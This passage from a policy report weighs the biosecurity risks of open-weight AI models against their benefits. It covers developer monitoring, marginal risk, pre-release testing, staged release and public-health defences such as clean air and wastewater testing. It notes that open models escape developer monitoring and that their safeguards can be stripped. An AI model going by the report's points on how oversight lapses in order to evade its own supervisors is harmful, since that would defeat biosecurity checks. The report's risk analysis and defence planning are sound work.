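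When a closed agent uses a freely downloadable biological tool, the agent's developer can still monitor the instructions it sends to the tool. If the agent is open-weight too, both can run on the user's computers, where no developer can monitor either of them. The Forum says its concerns may be greater for open-weight models, which people could modify and combine with other tools.

The brief draws on expert opinion and describes its conclusions as preliminary, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely that is. Even a good design is only a computer file until someone makes it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the gap between what AI can compute and what it can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. Consistent with this, few novices in Active Site's trial finished the core tasks.

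### Why people still want open models

Open-weight models have large benefits, some of which exist because no AI company monitors how the models are used. A hospital can use one to analyse patient records without sending them to an AI company. Amazon says customers told it that open weights give them control, since they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule could avoid it by running an open-weight model themselves.

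Open models also benefit scientists. The Forum's brief mentions a model that Google built from its open-weight Gemma family, which suggested a new approach to treating cancer in 2025. Open models can be very cheap. In bede.im's comparison, an answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek cost five cents, while a lower-rated one from Claude Opus 5 cost $2.15. If a laboratory in a poor country cannot qualify for trusted access, an open model may be the only good one available to it.

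Open weights also help people who work on safety. Outsiders can study the internals of an open model without asking permission or relying on the developer's account of it. He and colleagues used open-weight models to develop their improved probes, so some research that makes closed models safer depends on open ones.

The main argument against releasing a model is that nobody can reverse the release. If a company later discovers that the model is dangerous, it can do very little. Defenders of open models reply that a release should be judged against what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a second one probably adds little risk.

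Comparing a new model's risk with that of the previous one is a sensible test for one release but a poor one for a long series, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recognises. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the previous one, and every developer considers that acceptable, the risk after ten releases is 1.05^10, or about 1.6 times what it was at the start. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the models available two years earlier.

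*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how well safeguards for open-weight models will work and how much more risk these models pose than closed ones. The case for releasing an open model is strongest if it is no better at biology than models already available, and much weaker if it is the first open model that could do what Anthropic says Fable 5.1 can do.

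### Testing first and releasing in stages

Developers of open models have to find mistakes before release because, unlike developers of closed models, they can't correct them afterward. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every step before release more important. Testers should include versions of the model without safeguards, because a good score that depends on refusals may not last.

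SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biology tests for any model it buys or uses, and to offer some legal protection to developers who test early and fix what they find. These measures could influence an American company that wants government contracts, but would have little effect on Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the risks of open models an area of mutual interest between countries because the models cross borders easily, but countries are still far from agreeing on a common rule.

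Tests also become outdated. A model that is harmless by itself could become more dangerous months later, when someone publishes a biological tool that it can operate. A company can test a closed model again and add restrictions, but it can only warn people about an open one.

Developers could also release a model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first, then to the public through a monitored service, and only later as downloadable weights. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that governments should pay attention to this period, while few people have access to a new ability. Meanwhile, developers could learn how people use the model, and defenders could prepare for what it can do. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes a test of AI agents in biology, goes further and suggests keeping some of the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models while letting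 accredited researchers use them.

The delay is valuable only if someone uses it to strengthen defenses. Three months might be enough to update DNA screening software, but it is far too short to develop most vaccines or improve ventilation in a country's schools. A rival can also end the delay at any time by releasing a similar model. Staged release would therefore provide the most time if the leading open-weight developers, including the Chinese ones, agreed to it, but so far they have a commercial interest in releasing quickly.

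### Defences that do not depend on finding the attacker

Two kinds of protection still work after a model has spread. Checks on purchases of physical materials work whichever model the buyer used, though they offer little protection if the materials are ordinary. Public-health defences can work even if nobody noticed the conversation with the model, the purchases or the laboratory. The *Singapore Consensus* considers the wide spread of open models inevitable, so it calls for building resilience to their risks.

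Moderate defences can combine into a strong one against a disease that spreads between people. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others. The outbreak shrinks if that number falls below 1, so defences have to prevent more than 60% of infections. If cleaner indoor air prevents 40% of them and masks prevent 40% of the rest, each infected person infects 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.9 others. Neither measure would be enough alone. Both work even if nobody knows who released the pathogen or whether it came from nature.

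If infections double every four days, a health agency that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner can respond when there are an eighth as many cases. Wastewater testing, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine would be useful in a natural epidemic too. Cleaner air would also reduce flu and colds in the many years without an attack, whereas AI monitoring has no comparable benefit when there are no attackers to find.

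These defences are expensive and incomplete. SecureBio thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, and some people would fall ill before any response began. Someone also has to maintain the equipment for years after the last epidemic, when governments usually want to spend the money on something else. Even so, if capable models become free to download, these defences seem a better investment than trying to supervise every copy.

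Masks and clean air would help least against a poison such as the ricin in the Cologne plot, which does not spread from one person to another. Doctors would have to recognise the poisoning quickly and treat the people exposed, and some toxins have no antidote.
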